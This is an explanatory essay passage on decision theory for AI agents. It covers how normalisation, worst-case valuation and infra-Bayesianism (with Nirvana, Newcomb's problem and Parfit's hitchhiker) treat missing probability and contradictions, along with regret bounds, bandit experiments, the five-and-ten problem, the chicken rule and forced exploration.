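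Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised mixture learns any computable rule that predicts some of the bits, makes infinitely many predictions and is always right. The normalised probability of the bits the rule predicts tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. The proof shows that programs that get one of these bits wrong lose their influence. Because the rule is computable, we can detect a program's first mistake and cut off its output there. The weight of programs that print one finite string and then halt becomes negligible compared with the weight of programs that print the history so far and may continue.

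Without normalisation, the mixture can fail even on copied bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct a string by repeatedly estimating the weights of its two continuations. Whenever one weight exceeds a small limit, they add the other bit. This process must end, and the finished string has a short description, so it has substantial weight. Both of its continuations have very little weight, so nearly all the probability is missing at that point. Joining infinitely many such strings and doubling every bit gives a sequence in which the unnormalised probability of the correct copy repeatedly falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount.

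This failure is limited, because the missing probability doesn't go to the wrong bit. The ratio of the wrong bit's probability to the right bit's still tends to zero, so an agent that guesses the likelier bit will eventually guess every copy correctly. The missing probability matters if the agent has an alternative to guessing. Suppose the right bit has a probability of about 0.5 and the rest is missing. A correct guess earns a reward of 1, an incorrect guess earns 0 and declining to guess earns 0.6. If the agent assigns zero value to the missing probability, it values guessing at about 0.5 and declines, even though the pattern has never failed. After normalisation, it values guessing at nearly 1.

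Wyeth takes the result as partial support for viewing the gap as unallocated probability, since an agent that reads it as termination repeatedly expects an ending that doesn't come. The result also counts against worst-case valuation in this case, which values the guess at 0.5, as the termination reading does.

The original proof relied on an unpublished theorem that Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of the theorem but give a different proof, which also shows how quickly the normalised mixture learns. If the error is the probability given to the wrong bit, the squared errors on the predictable bits have a finite sum, so the agent's error on those bits can exceed 0.1 only finitely many times. However, the bound on this sum grows exponentially with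 the length of the program that describes the pattern, and ten more bits multiply it by more than a million.

For some patterns, the sum of the errors, unlike the sum of their squares, has no finite bound, whereas it does for a fully computable sequence. Labelling rules that run within a fixed time limit are easier to learn, and their bound on squared errors grows only polynomially with the rule's length. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that the unnormalised mixture fails for some choices of universal semimeasure but not all.

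### Is pessimism justified?

Normalisation and worst-case valuation both treat missing probability as ignorance, but they handle that ignorance differently. In his essay, Wyeth finds no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a better justified form of normalisation might replace it. Kosoy defends planning for the worst case, which is also how infra-Bayesian agents choose actions.

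A common objection to worst-case planning is that the worst case can be the same whatever we do. For example, you might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, and no sensible person chooses plans by how well they work in that case. Kosoy replies that an agent can still have a prior over many hypotheses, including one that limits the probability of a stroke. If the agent learns that this hypothesis is accurate, it plans accordingly. It assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, so it pursues only gains that it can, in effect, prove.

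Kosoy's second argument concerns agents with limited computing power. Such an agent could assign probabilities to everything by assuming that the universe is simple and easy to compute, but that assumption is false. A worst-case agent needs only to assume that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that it can exploit. This is a good reason for leaving gaps in a hypothesis, but not for filling them with the worst outcome rather than, say, an average one.

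One reader of Wyeth's essay partly defends pessimism by arguing that an agent can't steer the parts of the future it doesn't understand. Those parts will probably turn out about average, which is worse than what a capable agent could achieve by steering them. This supports giving the missing probability a value below the agent's usual results, though not the lowest possible value.

Wyeth considers another possible reason. After any easily described history, a short program can behave normally up to that point and then print the worst possible continuation, provided that a program can calculate what the worst is and the agent's actions don't affect it. The universal mixture gives such a program substantial weight. But under similar conditions there is also a short program for the best continuation, so the mixture may resemble the Hurwicz criterion more than pure pessimism. As *Hurwicz's Criterion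 of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, this rule gives an option the score

α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case,

where the agent chooses the weight α.

Kosoy showed that a worst-case agent can reproduce any choice made by the Hurwicz criterion. We take the option that the criterion recommends and find the distribution in the credal set that is best for it. We then mix that distribution, with weight α, into every distribution in the set. Under the new set, the recommended option's worst expected payoff equals its Hurwicz score, and no other option's worst expected payoff exceeds its own score, so the recommended option remains the best choice. Worst-case planning is therefore more flexible than it looks, but the result gives an agent no reason to be pessimistic about the set it started with.

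### The machine after a C

Normalisation does not help when the machine prints a C, because H1 and H2 both gave C probability zero and the formula again requires dividing zero by zero. Sterkenburg borrows a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly to describe such a predictor as going "into a coma". It drops out of the mixture and the other predictors carry on, but after a C this agent has no hypotheses left.

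Even if some programs still make a prediction, normalisation can give them too much influence. Suppose 0.999 of the weight is on programs that make no prediction after a C, and 0.001 is on a program that assigns probability 1 to a sensor fault. After normalising, the agent is certain of a fault and values CONTINUE at 0.9. Worst-case valuation instead gives CONTINUE a value of 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.10, so the agent checks.

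Worst-case valuation can also give an answer when no hypothesis is left, but only after a further step. The original H1 and H2 had no missing probability before the C, so the core of their mixture contains only one distribution, which rules out C. The designer could treat a refuted hypothesis as one that has stopped predicting, or could leave a little probability missing from both hypotheses from the start, say 0.001. With the second option, the core would include distributions that give C a probability of up to 0.001 and a fault after it any probability from 0 to 1.

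With either change, CONTINUE is worth 0.1 because its worst case is a new regime. CHECK is worth 0.6 under both causes, so the agent checks. Unlike a probability floor, the gap can be any size and doesn't require the designer to set a ratio between a fault and a new regime. With the Hurwicz criterion, CONTINUE would score 0.1 + 0.8α, where α replaces the probability of a fault used before, and the agent would continue only if α were above 0.625.

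The agent also doesn't exploit the contradiction at the lever. Even if the gap there allows the excluded outcome worth 1,000, worst-case valuation never counts that payoff. Pulling the lever is therefore worth at most 0.5, so the agent prefers CHECK.

This success with the C depends on the agent still knowing what reward each action gives. If the C also makes the agent uncertain about those rewards, and any reward down to 0 is possible, then CHECK and CONTINUE both have a worst case of 0. The agent is indifferent between them, as it was with the termination state.

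The agent may also remain cautious for too long. Suppose the machine prints a thousand ordinary As and Bs after the C. The core still contains distributions under which these symbols came from a new regime, because the gap placed no restrictions on what could follow a C. So CONTINUE is still worth 0.1, and the agent will keep checking unless an inspection gives it new hypotheses.

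## Counting contradiction as the best outcome: infra-Bayesianism

An agent using worst-case valuation could respond to a C only because the designer had left a gap in its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism makes such gaps a normal part of a hypothesis and adds a rule for updating them. Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in 2020. It grew out of Kosoy's research agenda on learning theory and AI alignment, as Brittany Gelb explains in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

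Infra-Bayesianism gives a contradiction the highest value that any outcome can have. The agent also plans for the worst case, which can cancel any incentive to exploit contradictions. Whether it does depends on how the designer arranges the hypotheses.

### A measure and a constant

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of pairs (m, b). The measure m gives each possible history a weight of zero or more, and these weights need not sum to one. The constant b is value that the agent has already secured, whatever happens next. If f(h) is the utility of history h, the score of a pair is

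m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of m(h) × f(h) over all histories h.

The hypothesis's value is the lowest score of any pair in it. At the start, each m is usually an ordinary probability distribution and each b is zero, so the hypothesis is a credal set.

When the agent observes something, it changes every pair in the same way. It cuts m down to the histories that fit the observation, then adds to b the utility that the discarded histories would have contributed to the score. It does not rescale what is left of m.

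Kosoy and Appel use a fair coin to justify keeping track of value in histories that did not happen. The agent sees how the coin lands and then calls heads or tails. It could be in either of two environments, to which it assigns no probabilities. In COPY, it earns 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE, it earns 0.5 for either call if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads.

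| Plan | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent plans to always call tails. Suppose the coin now lands heads. If the agent ignores the branch where it lands tails, calling heads yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE, while calling tails yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE. Both calls have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

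The constant b restores the agent's reason to call tails. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have called tails, so b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE. With these constants, calling heads is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE, and calling tails is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE. The worst case is 0.25 for heads and 0.5 for tails, the same as before the toss, so the agent calls tails. This agreement between a plan and later choices is called dynamic consistency.

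One can ask why an agent that has seen heads should care what its earlier self wanted. Kosoy replies that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties an agent's later beliefs to its prior. Guarantees about learning compare an agent's results with what was possible from the start, so an agent that abandons its plan may lose those guarantees. But Kosoy accepts that an agent sometimes has good reason to trust its later reasoning more, for example after running new calculations.

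### Why the agent doesn't rescale

With a prior and ordinary hypotheses, the unscaled update gives the same choices as Bayes' rule. After a B, an infra-Bayesian agent can keep the prior at 0.6 and 0.4 and cut the hypotheses, so that H1's measure totals 0.1 and H2's totals 0.5. As with the termination state, every action is then worth 0.26 times its rescaled value plus the same constant, so the best action doesn't change. Both agents record that H2 predicted the B five times better than H1, the Bayesian agent in its prior and the infra-Bayesian agent in the sizes of the measures.

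The sizes matter more when the agent has no probabilities for the members of a hypothesis. If one member gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, rescaling each to one would erase the difference, and there would be no prior to preserve it. The agent can rescale the whole hypothesis if the numbers become inconveniently small, as long as it applies the same factor and shift to every member.

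### When an observation refutes a member

A refuted member of a hypothesis has no measure left, only its constant b, which is the same whatever the agent does next. The member's effect on the agent's choice depends on whether b is high or low.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.9 whenever the machine prints an A or a B, and its hypothesis has two members, OLD and OPEN. OLD is the original mixture, which gives C a probability of zero. OPEN gives C a probability of 0.2 and attributes C to a new regime. When a C appears, OLD is reduced to the constant 0.9, while OPEN keeps a measure of 0.2 and has a constant of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

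| | CHECK | CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|
| OLD | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| OPEN | 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Worst case | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The agent checks. OLD has dropped out, because its constant is too high to be the worst case for either action.

Suppose that under OLD, an A or a B yields only 0.5. After a C, OLD then contributes a constant 0.5, which is the worst case for both actions, so the agent is indifferent between them. Its plan could never have guaranteed more than 0.5, because OLD might have been true. Nothing the agent does after a C can improve that guarantee, because a C never appears under OLD. This reasoning is consistent, but the agent has now seen a C, and CHECK is clearly better under OPEN, the only member that allows one.

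The designer can avoid this by making OLD and OPEN separate hypotheses with prior weights. The agent then adds their weighted values instead of taking the lower value. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, CHECK is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.534 and CONTINUE is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.524. OLD contributes 0.45 to both, so the choice depends only on OPEN. Similarly, if the agent gives a prior weight to a hypothesis under which it is doomed whatever it does, that hypothesis doesn't affect its choice.

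If the C refutes every member of every hypothesis, only constants remain, so the agent is indifferent between CHECK and CONTINUE. The unscaled update never divides by zero, but it still leads the agent to ignore a true anomaly. Rescaling would bring the division by zero back, because it divides by the difference in value between a guaranteed payoff of 1 and a guaranteed payoff of 0, which is zero when no measure is left. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore relies on having at least one hypothesis vague enough to allow the C.

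### The value of a contradiction

Adding information to a hypothesis removes some of its members. The agent looks only at the lowest score, so removing members can raise the value of the hypothesis but never lower it. If the information is contradictory, no members are left. Mathematicians define the minimum of an empty set as infinity, so a contradiction is worth infinity if utilities can be any real number. If utilities have to lie between 0 and 1, a contradiction is worth 1, and the theory represents it by the pair (0, 1), where 0 is the zero measure and 1 is the secured value.

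This value matters when the agent conditions on its own action. After an observation, the agent assigns the discarded histories their real utility. After choosing an action, it no longer cares what would have happened under a different choice, so it has to assign some other value to the histories in which it chose differently.

Counting the discarded part as 0 would be a poor choice, because the agent could end up planning around a member that predicted its action badly. Suppose one member gave the action a probability of 0.2, another gave it 0.8, and the action yields 0.5 under both. Their scores are then 0.1 and 0.4, and the agent plans around the first member because its score is lower. Counting the discarded part as 1 changes the scores to 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent plans around the second member, which predicted the action well. Appel proves that counting the discarded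 part as 1 is the same as keeping the histories that fit the action unchanged and replacing all the others with a contradiction.

### Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel first used this idea as a trick for problems in which someone predicts what the agent will do. Their agent considers one environment for each prediction. If its action contradicts that environment's prediction, it enters Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of maximal value.

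Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A player can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box containing $1. Before the player chooses, a predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

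If Nirvana is worth at least 10, the agent takes one box. Murphy, the worst-case adversary, never picks a wrong prediction, because that would send the agent to Nirvana. The agent therefore plans as though the predictor were always right. It doesn't choose an action in the hope of reaching Nirvana, because for each action Murphy can pick the column in which the prediction was correct.

Appel later showed that Nirvana, which at first looked like an arbitrary addition, follows from conditioning. Suppose a hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent's actions, as a set of distributions over complete histories. To find out what an action leads to, the agent conditions on taking it. If the action matches the history, the next observation in that history follows. If it doesn't, the result is a contradiction, which is assigned the maximum value. Treating that contradiction as a state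 the agent can enter but never leave gives Nirvana. This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, although it assumes worst-case planning and counts discarded histories as 1.

Worst-case planning does not work if contradictions have the lowest value. Suppose a wrong prediction in Newcomb's problem leads to an outcome worth 0. The worst case for every policy is then a wrong prediction, so taking one box and taking both look equally good. An agent that planned for the best case could still choose, since the best case is 10 for one box and 1 for both. Kosoy prefers worst-case planning because it provides a guarantee that best-case planning does not. If the true environment is among those that a hypothesis allows, the agent can expect at least the value of its worst case.

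Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version in which hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations it runs, represents contradictions as missing mass. Its hypotheses are sets of subprobabilities. The agent has nonnegative losses instead of rewards and tries to minimize its highest expected loss. Missing mass adds a loss of 0, the best possible outcome. Each set also includes every smaller version of the measures in it. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because removing mass can't increase the expected loss and the agent plans for the highest.

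The earlier probe example shows the connection with Nirvana. The reading had a probability of 0.8 and a payoff of 0.4, and the other 0.2 of the probability was missing. If we subtract each payoff from 1 to get a loss, WAIT has a loss of 0.5 and PROBE has a loss of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the agent probes. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a value of 0.52, which is what we got for PROBE by giving the missing probability a payoff of 1.

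### Parfit's hitchhiker

Nirvana works less well if a mispredicted agent rarely gets the chance to show that the prediction was wrong. In a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. The driver is good at predicting people, and will take the traveller to the city only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival. Once in the city, a selfish traveller has no reason to pay, but travellers who wouldn't pay usually die in the desert.

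In Appel's version, the traveller reaches the city with probability 0.99 if the driver expects them to pay, and 0.01 if the driver expects them not to. Surviving and paying is worth 0.4, surviving without paying is worth 0.5, and dying is worth 0. If the driver's expectation always matches the traveller's policy, paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the traveller should pay.

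With Nirvana, the traveller also has to consider wrong predictions. If N is the value of Nirvana, the scores after arriving in the city are:

| | Driver expected payment | Driver expected no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N |
| Don't pay | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

If N is 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for not paying, which are the correct values. If N is 1, the worst case for paying falls to 0.01, while not paying stays at 0.005. The traveller still pays, but the value of paying is far too low. This happens because Murphy can let the driver predict wrongly, and then the traveller usually dies in the desert and so has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching Nirvana. Appel points out that small changes to a problem like this can make the agent choose wrongly.

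The worst case for paying reaches its proper value of 0.396 once N is at least 39.6. But if the driver never makes mistakes, no value of N helps, because a traveller whom the driver expected not to pay has no chance of reaching the city and proving the driver wrong. Both actions then have a worst case of 0.

Appel gives a general condition for when Nirvana is safe to use. It compares the probability that the agent will be able to refute a wrong prediction with the amount by which that prediction changes the probabilities of what happens. For the traveller who pays, these are 0.01 and 0.99. The second is 99 times the first, so Nirvana will give the right values if it is worth at least 99 times the best ordinary outcome. In Newcomb's problem, Nirvana can be worth much less, because the player always gets to choose and so can always refute a wrong prediction.

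The theory can also represent the hitchhiker exactly without Nirvana, by making each hypothesis depend on the traveller's whole policy. Appel uses Nirvana because it lets the environment respond only to individual actions, which makes practical learning algorithms easier to develop.

### A second hypothesis for the probe

A large N helps the hitchhiker, but it also gives an agent more reason to exploit a contradiction. In the probe example, the agent has only one hypothesis, GAP. PROBE is worth 0.32 + 0.2 × N, which is 0.52 if N is 1, so the agent probes. Planning for the worst case doesn't prevent this, because the agent has no other hypothesis under which probing could turn out worse.

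Another hypothesis, SURE, predicts with certainty that the probe will produce the reading worth 0.4. If GAP and SURE are members of the same set, the worst case for PROBE is 0.4 and the agent waits, even if N is 100 or infinity. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't try to reach Nirvana, because for every action it could take, at least one member of the set has to describe what happens without a contradiction.

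The protection is weaker if GAP and SURE are separate hypotheses with prior weights. If SURE has weight p, PROBE is worth

0.52(1 − p) + 0.40p = 0.52 − 0.12p,

which is more than 0.5 as long as p is below 1/6. An agent that gives SURE a weight of 0.1 will therefore probe. But each ordinary reading reduces GAP's measure to 0.8 of what it was and leaves SURE's alone. If the agent considers one probe at a time, it stops after three readings. With N equal to 100, it would stop only after 34. With an infinite N it would never stop, because any positive weight on GAP would make PROBE infinitely valuable.

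A designer therefore faces a conflict. Separate hypotheses were better for responding to a C, because in a single set a refuted member with a low constant could make the agent indifferent. A single set is better for the probe, because SURE limits the value of PROBE however large N is, but this requires the designer to think of SURE.

### What the theory guarantees

Infra-Bayesianism is mainly meant to guarantee reasonable results when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Classical guarantees limit an agent's regret only in the environments it considers. Regret is the difference between what the agent earns and what the best policy would have earned.

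*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which even the best policy for an agent's prior does badly. The agent observes a message in Morse code promising a long run of good observations if it keeps taking an action that is bad for it until a certain turn. The agent complies, but the good observations never come. A new message contains an apology and another promise. The agent may comply again because, although the hypotheses under which the new promise is true have a small prior, all the others make such a message far less likely still. As with the probability floors, the agent's action depends on the ratio between two tiny numbers.

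An infra-Bayesian guarantee applies to any environment that fits a partial description. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each of its models assigns a set of distributions to every action. Nature can pick a different distribution from the set each time, and can base its choice on what the agent did before. The value V of a model is the highest expected reward per round that some action guarantees. The agent's regret over T rounds is

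T × V − its expected total reward,

calculated for the worst environment that fits the model.

For example, one model of the printing machine might specify only that CHECK always gives a reward of at least 0.6, so the model's value is at least 0.6. If this model is true and the agent's regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward will eventually be close to 0.6 or higher, even if every more detailed model is false. If several models are true, the agent does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees, or better.

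Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds do not meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows as T to a power below 1. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of how nature behaves and chooses actions that will either earn a good reward or help distinguish between the models. The analysis uses subprobabilities to weight each model. A model whose squared distance from the estimate is twice the limit can still count, but with a weight of at most one half.

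They also improve on earlier results in two special cases. In the first, an agent learns over T episodes, each with H steps, in a world with S states and A actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound grows as H√(S³AT), whereas an earlier one grew as H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 instead of 10,000. In the second, a bandit problem with linear structure, their bound is proportional to the dimension of the class of models instead of its square. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is still unknown whether an efficient one could match the first bound's dependence on T.

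These results replace realizability with the weaker assumption that at least one of the agent's partial descriptions is true. If C contradicts all of them, this assumption is false too, and the bounds no longer apply.

### Experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working reinforcement learning agent based on the theory. A hypothesis can contain infinitely many pairs, but the program stores only the corner points of the set, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. The update creates no new corners, so the list doesn't grow. With a single pair, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandit problems.

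In the main learning experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. Some worlds were risky, and in those the better arm sometimes gave a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but it had no probability for whether the world was risky and planned for the worse of the two possibilities.

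| Chance that a world was risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and as well as one with an accurate prior. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per pull on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent avoided catastrophes by almost never pulling the better arm.

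The infra-Bayesian agent was similarly cautious in another experiment. One arm's chance of paying 1 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the other's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have kept choosing it even if the first arm had paid more for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent switched. The Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case, but each was certain of one extreme combination of payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

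They also tested Newcomb's problem with payoffs of $1 and $10. If the predictor is right with probability a, the expected payoff is 10a for taking one box and 11 − 10a for taking both, so taking one box is better when a is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every level of accuracy. However, the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and had made its hypothesis depend directly on its policy, so the agent did not need to learn anything or use Nirvana.

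None of these experiments includes an anomaly. A reward of −1,000 rules out every hypothesis in which the world is safe, but the agent still has the hypotheses in which it is risky. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and decisions that do not affect later rounds, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Criticism and replies

David Matolcsi, who wrote *Performance guarantees* after studying the theory in detail, judges its general guarantees for learning agents to be "pretty weak", but finds it plausible that the theory brings us closer to solving the problem. Like classical theory, it has trouble with traps, which are actions with permanent consequences. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first move gives the agent the best possible rewards forever and going right gives it the worst, while in another environment the reverse is true. No policy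 has low regret in both, and the agent can't experiment to find out which it is in. Infra-Bayesianism was not designed to solve this.

Other critics worry that the agent will treat everything it doesn't understand as an enemy. If a physics experiment produced data the agent couldn't explain, it might blow up the laboratory in case the data had put a hostile program on a computer there. It might also waste energy so that no adversary could use it. Kosoy and Appel reply, as Kosoy did to the stroke objection, that the agent's prior includes hypotheses that restrict what Murphy can do.

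Appel works through the energy example with two hypotheses. Under NORMAL, the world behaves as we expect, and under HOSTILE, the harm Murphy can do increases with the available energy. If burning the energy is worth 0.2 under both, while acting normally is worth 1 under NORMAL and 0 under HOSTILE, the agent acts normally when NORMAL has a prior above 0.2. This answers the objection for an agent with a sensible prior, but the designer again has to choose that prior. An agent that put NORMAL and HOSTILE in the same set, with no weights, would burn the energy, because the worst case is 0.2 for burning it and 0 for acting normally.

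## When the agent's own action is what it ruled out

An agent that predicts itself can rule out its own actions as well as events outside it. Suppose the hypotheses about the printing machine also describe the agent, and all of them predict with certainty that the agent will choose CONTINUE, so CHECK has probability zero. If the agent calculates the expected value of CHECK by conditioning on choosing it, it has to divide zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

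Philosophers call this way of valuing actions evidential decision theory, because the agent treats each action as evidence about the world. Soares and Fallenstein note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that if the agent and its world are deterministic, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take, so the zero doesn't require a strange prior.

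The agent can't choose whether the machine prints a C, but it does choose its own actions, and this makes two further mistakes possible. It can avoid an action forever because of what it believes the action would bring, and so never test that belief. Or, if its model gives contradictions a high value, it can produce one whenever it likes by doing what it predicted it would not do.

One formal version of evidential decision theory ignores actions that have probability zero. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the example of an agent that can take $1 or $100 and is certain it will take the $1. The agent never considers the $100, so it takes the $1, as it predicted. Spohn made the general point in 1977 that such an agent might do anything, whatever it knows about the world, if its beliefs about its own actions are extreme enough. A Popper function would supply the missing expected value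 for taking the $100, but its axioms allow any value. If the designer stores a value of $0, the agent takes the $1 and never finds out that the stored value was wrong.

### The cosmic ray problem

A common defence of evidential decision theory is that no agent should be certain of its own actions, because a cosmic ray might hit its circuits and change what it does. *Functional Decision Theory* replies with a problem in which the agent allows for this and still chooses badly.

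The agent again chooses between $1 and $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it always means to take the $1. It would then take the $100 only if a ray hit, so it values the $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. Its belief that only a ray could make it take the $100 is true, but only because it acts on that belief.

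A little more uncertainty can free the agent. Let q be the probability of a ray and s the probability that the agent deliberately chooses the $100. When both are small, the probability of a ray, given that the agent takes the $100, is about q/(s + q). If q is one in a million, the values are:

| Chance of deliberately choosing $100 | Chance of a ray, given that it takes $100 | Value of taking $100 |
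|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | −$400 |
| 10 in a million | 0.09 | $9 |
| 1,000 in a million | 0.001 | $99 |

Taking the $1 is worth about $1 in every row, so the agent chooses the $100 only if it considers a deliberate choice at least nine times as likely as a ray. As with the probability floors, the decision depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities. An agent that is sure it will take the $100 is just as stuck, though on the better option, because taking the $1 would then be evidence of a ray and would look worth −$999.

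Causal decision theory avoids the problem. An agent that follows it evaluates each action by holding fixed everything the action doesn't cause. Choosing the $100 doesn't cause cosmic rays, so the agent values that choice at about $100. If someone told the agent that it takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray hits it, the agent would take the $100 anyway and prove them wrong.

The agent then needs a causal model in which its action is a separate part, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that we know how to build one for an agent made of transistors that can overheat. Causal decision theory can also do badly when an agent faces a copy of itself. Suppose the agent and an exact copy each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so the theory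 compares the agent's options with the copy's choice held fixed, and defecting gets 1 more either way. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they were certain to choose alike and would have got 2 each by cooperating.

### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason by logical proof can reject a good action even when there are no rays. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and receives the amount it takes. It knows its own program and its environment's program. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

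Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the 5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get 5, and the part about the 10 holds because a statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
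3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5. Its proof that the 10 is worthless depends on the agent not taking the 10. More thinking doesn't help, since the conclusion follows correctly from the agent's own program.

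The agent could instead look for the shortest proof about each action's reward. In this simple environment, the shortest proof gives the right values. But if we make the environment harder to predict without changing the rewards, the proof of the right values gets longer, while the misleading proof stays almost the same length.

A similar failure affects agents that learn. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them, using a market in which simple programs bet on what is true. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes the 5, and far too pessimistically on what happens if it takes the 10. The agent believes the market and takes the 5. Because the agent did not take the 10,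 the market cancels every bet on what would happen if it did, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

One reader of the essay suggested forcing the market to give every action at least a small probability. The reply was that this wouldn't cost the trader any money. The agent has to take the 10 sometimes, because expecting that it might do so doesn't settle any bets.

### Taking an action because it was proved untaken

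The agent can block misleading proofs with the chicken rule, under which it immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so none exists as long as the agent's logic is consistent, and the agent never has to apply the rule. Proof-based agents of this kind follow modal decision theory.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gets the same protection without an explicit rule. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the agent looks for an action that it can prove leads to that outcome, and it takes the first one it finds. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, because a false condition implies anything. It would then take the action, contradicting its proof that it would not. In effect, the agent gives a contradiction the highest possible value,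 which does no harm because the contradiction never occurs.

The same procedure fails when the agent evaluates something other than itself. Suppose it evaluates a fixed program that always chooses LOW, in a world where HIGH pays 3, MEDIUM pays 2 and LOW pays 1. The agent can prove that the program won't choose MEDIUM, so it can also prove that choosing MEDIUM would pay 3. If the agent considers MEDIUM first, it recommends MEDIUM. The program's choice doesn't depend on the recommendation, so recommending MEDIUM doesn't invalidate the proof.

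The chicken rule also has practical limits. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. The procedure can identify a good action only if some proof connects that action to an outcome, and such proofs may not exist in a world with chance events.

### Forced exploration

Learning agents use exploration for the same purpose. In logical inductor decision theory, the agent takes every available action with some small probability, often called epsilon. It can do this by taking any action it has become too sure it won't take. The agent then sees what follows from each action. In the repeated five-and-ten problem, it learns to take the 10 in all but a small share of rounds.

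Exploration also solves the cosmic ray problem, but only if it is frequent enough. If the agent explores the $100 once in a billion rounds while rays arrive once in a million, then nearly all its experience of the $100 comes from rays, and the $100 still looks worth about −$899. If it explores once in a thousand rounds, the estimated value rises to $99.

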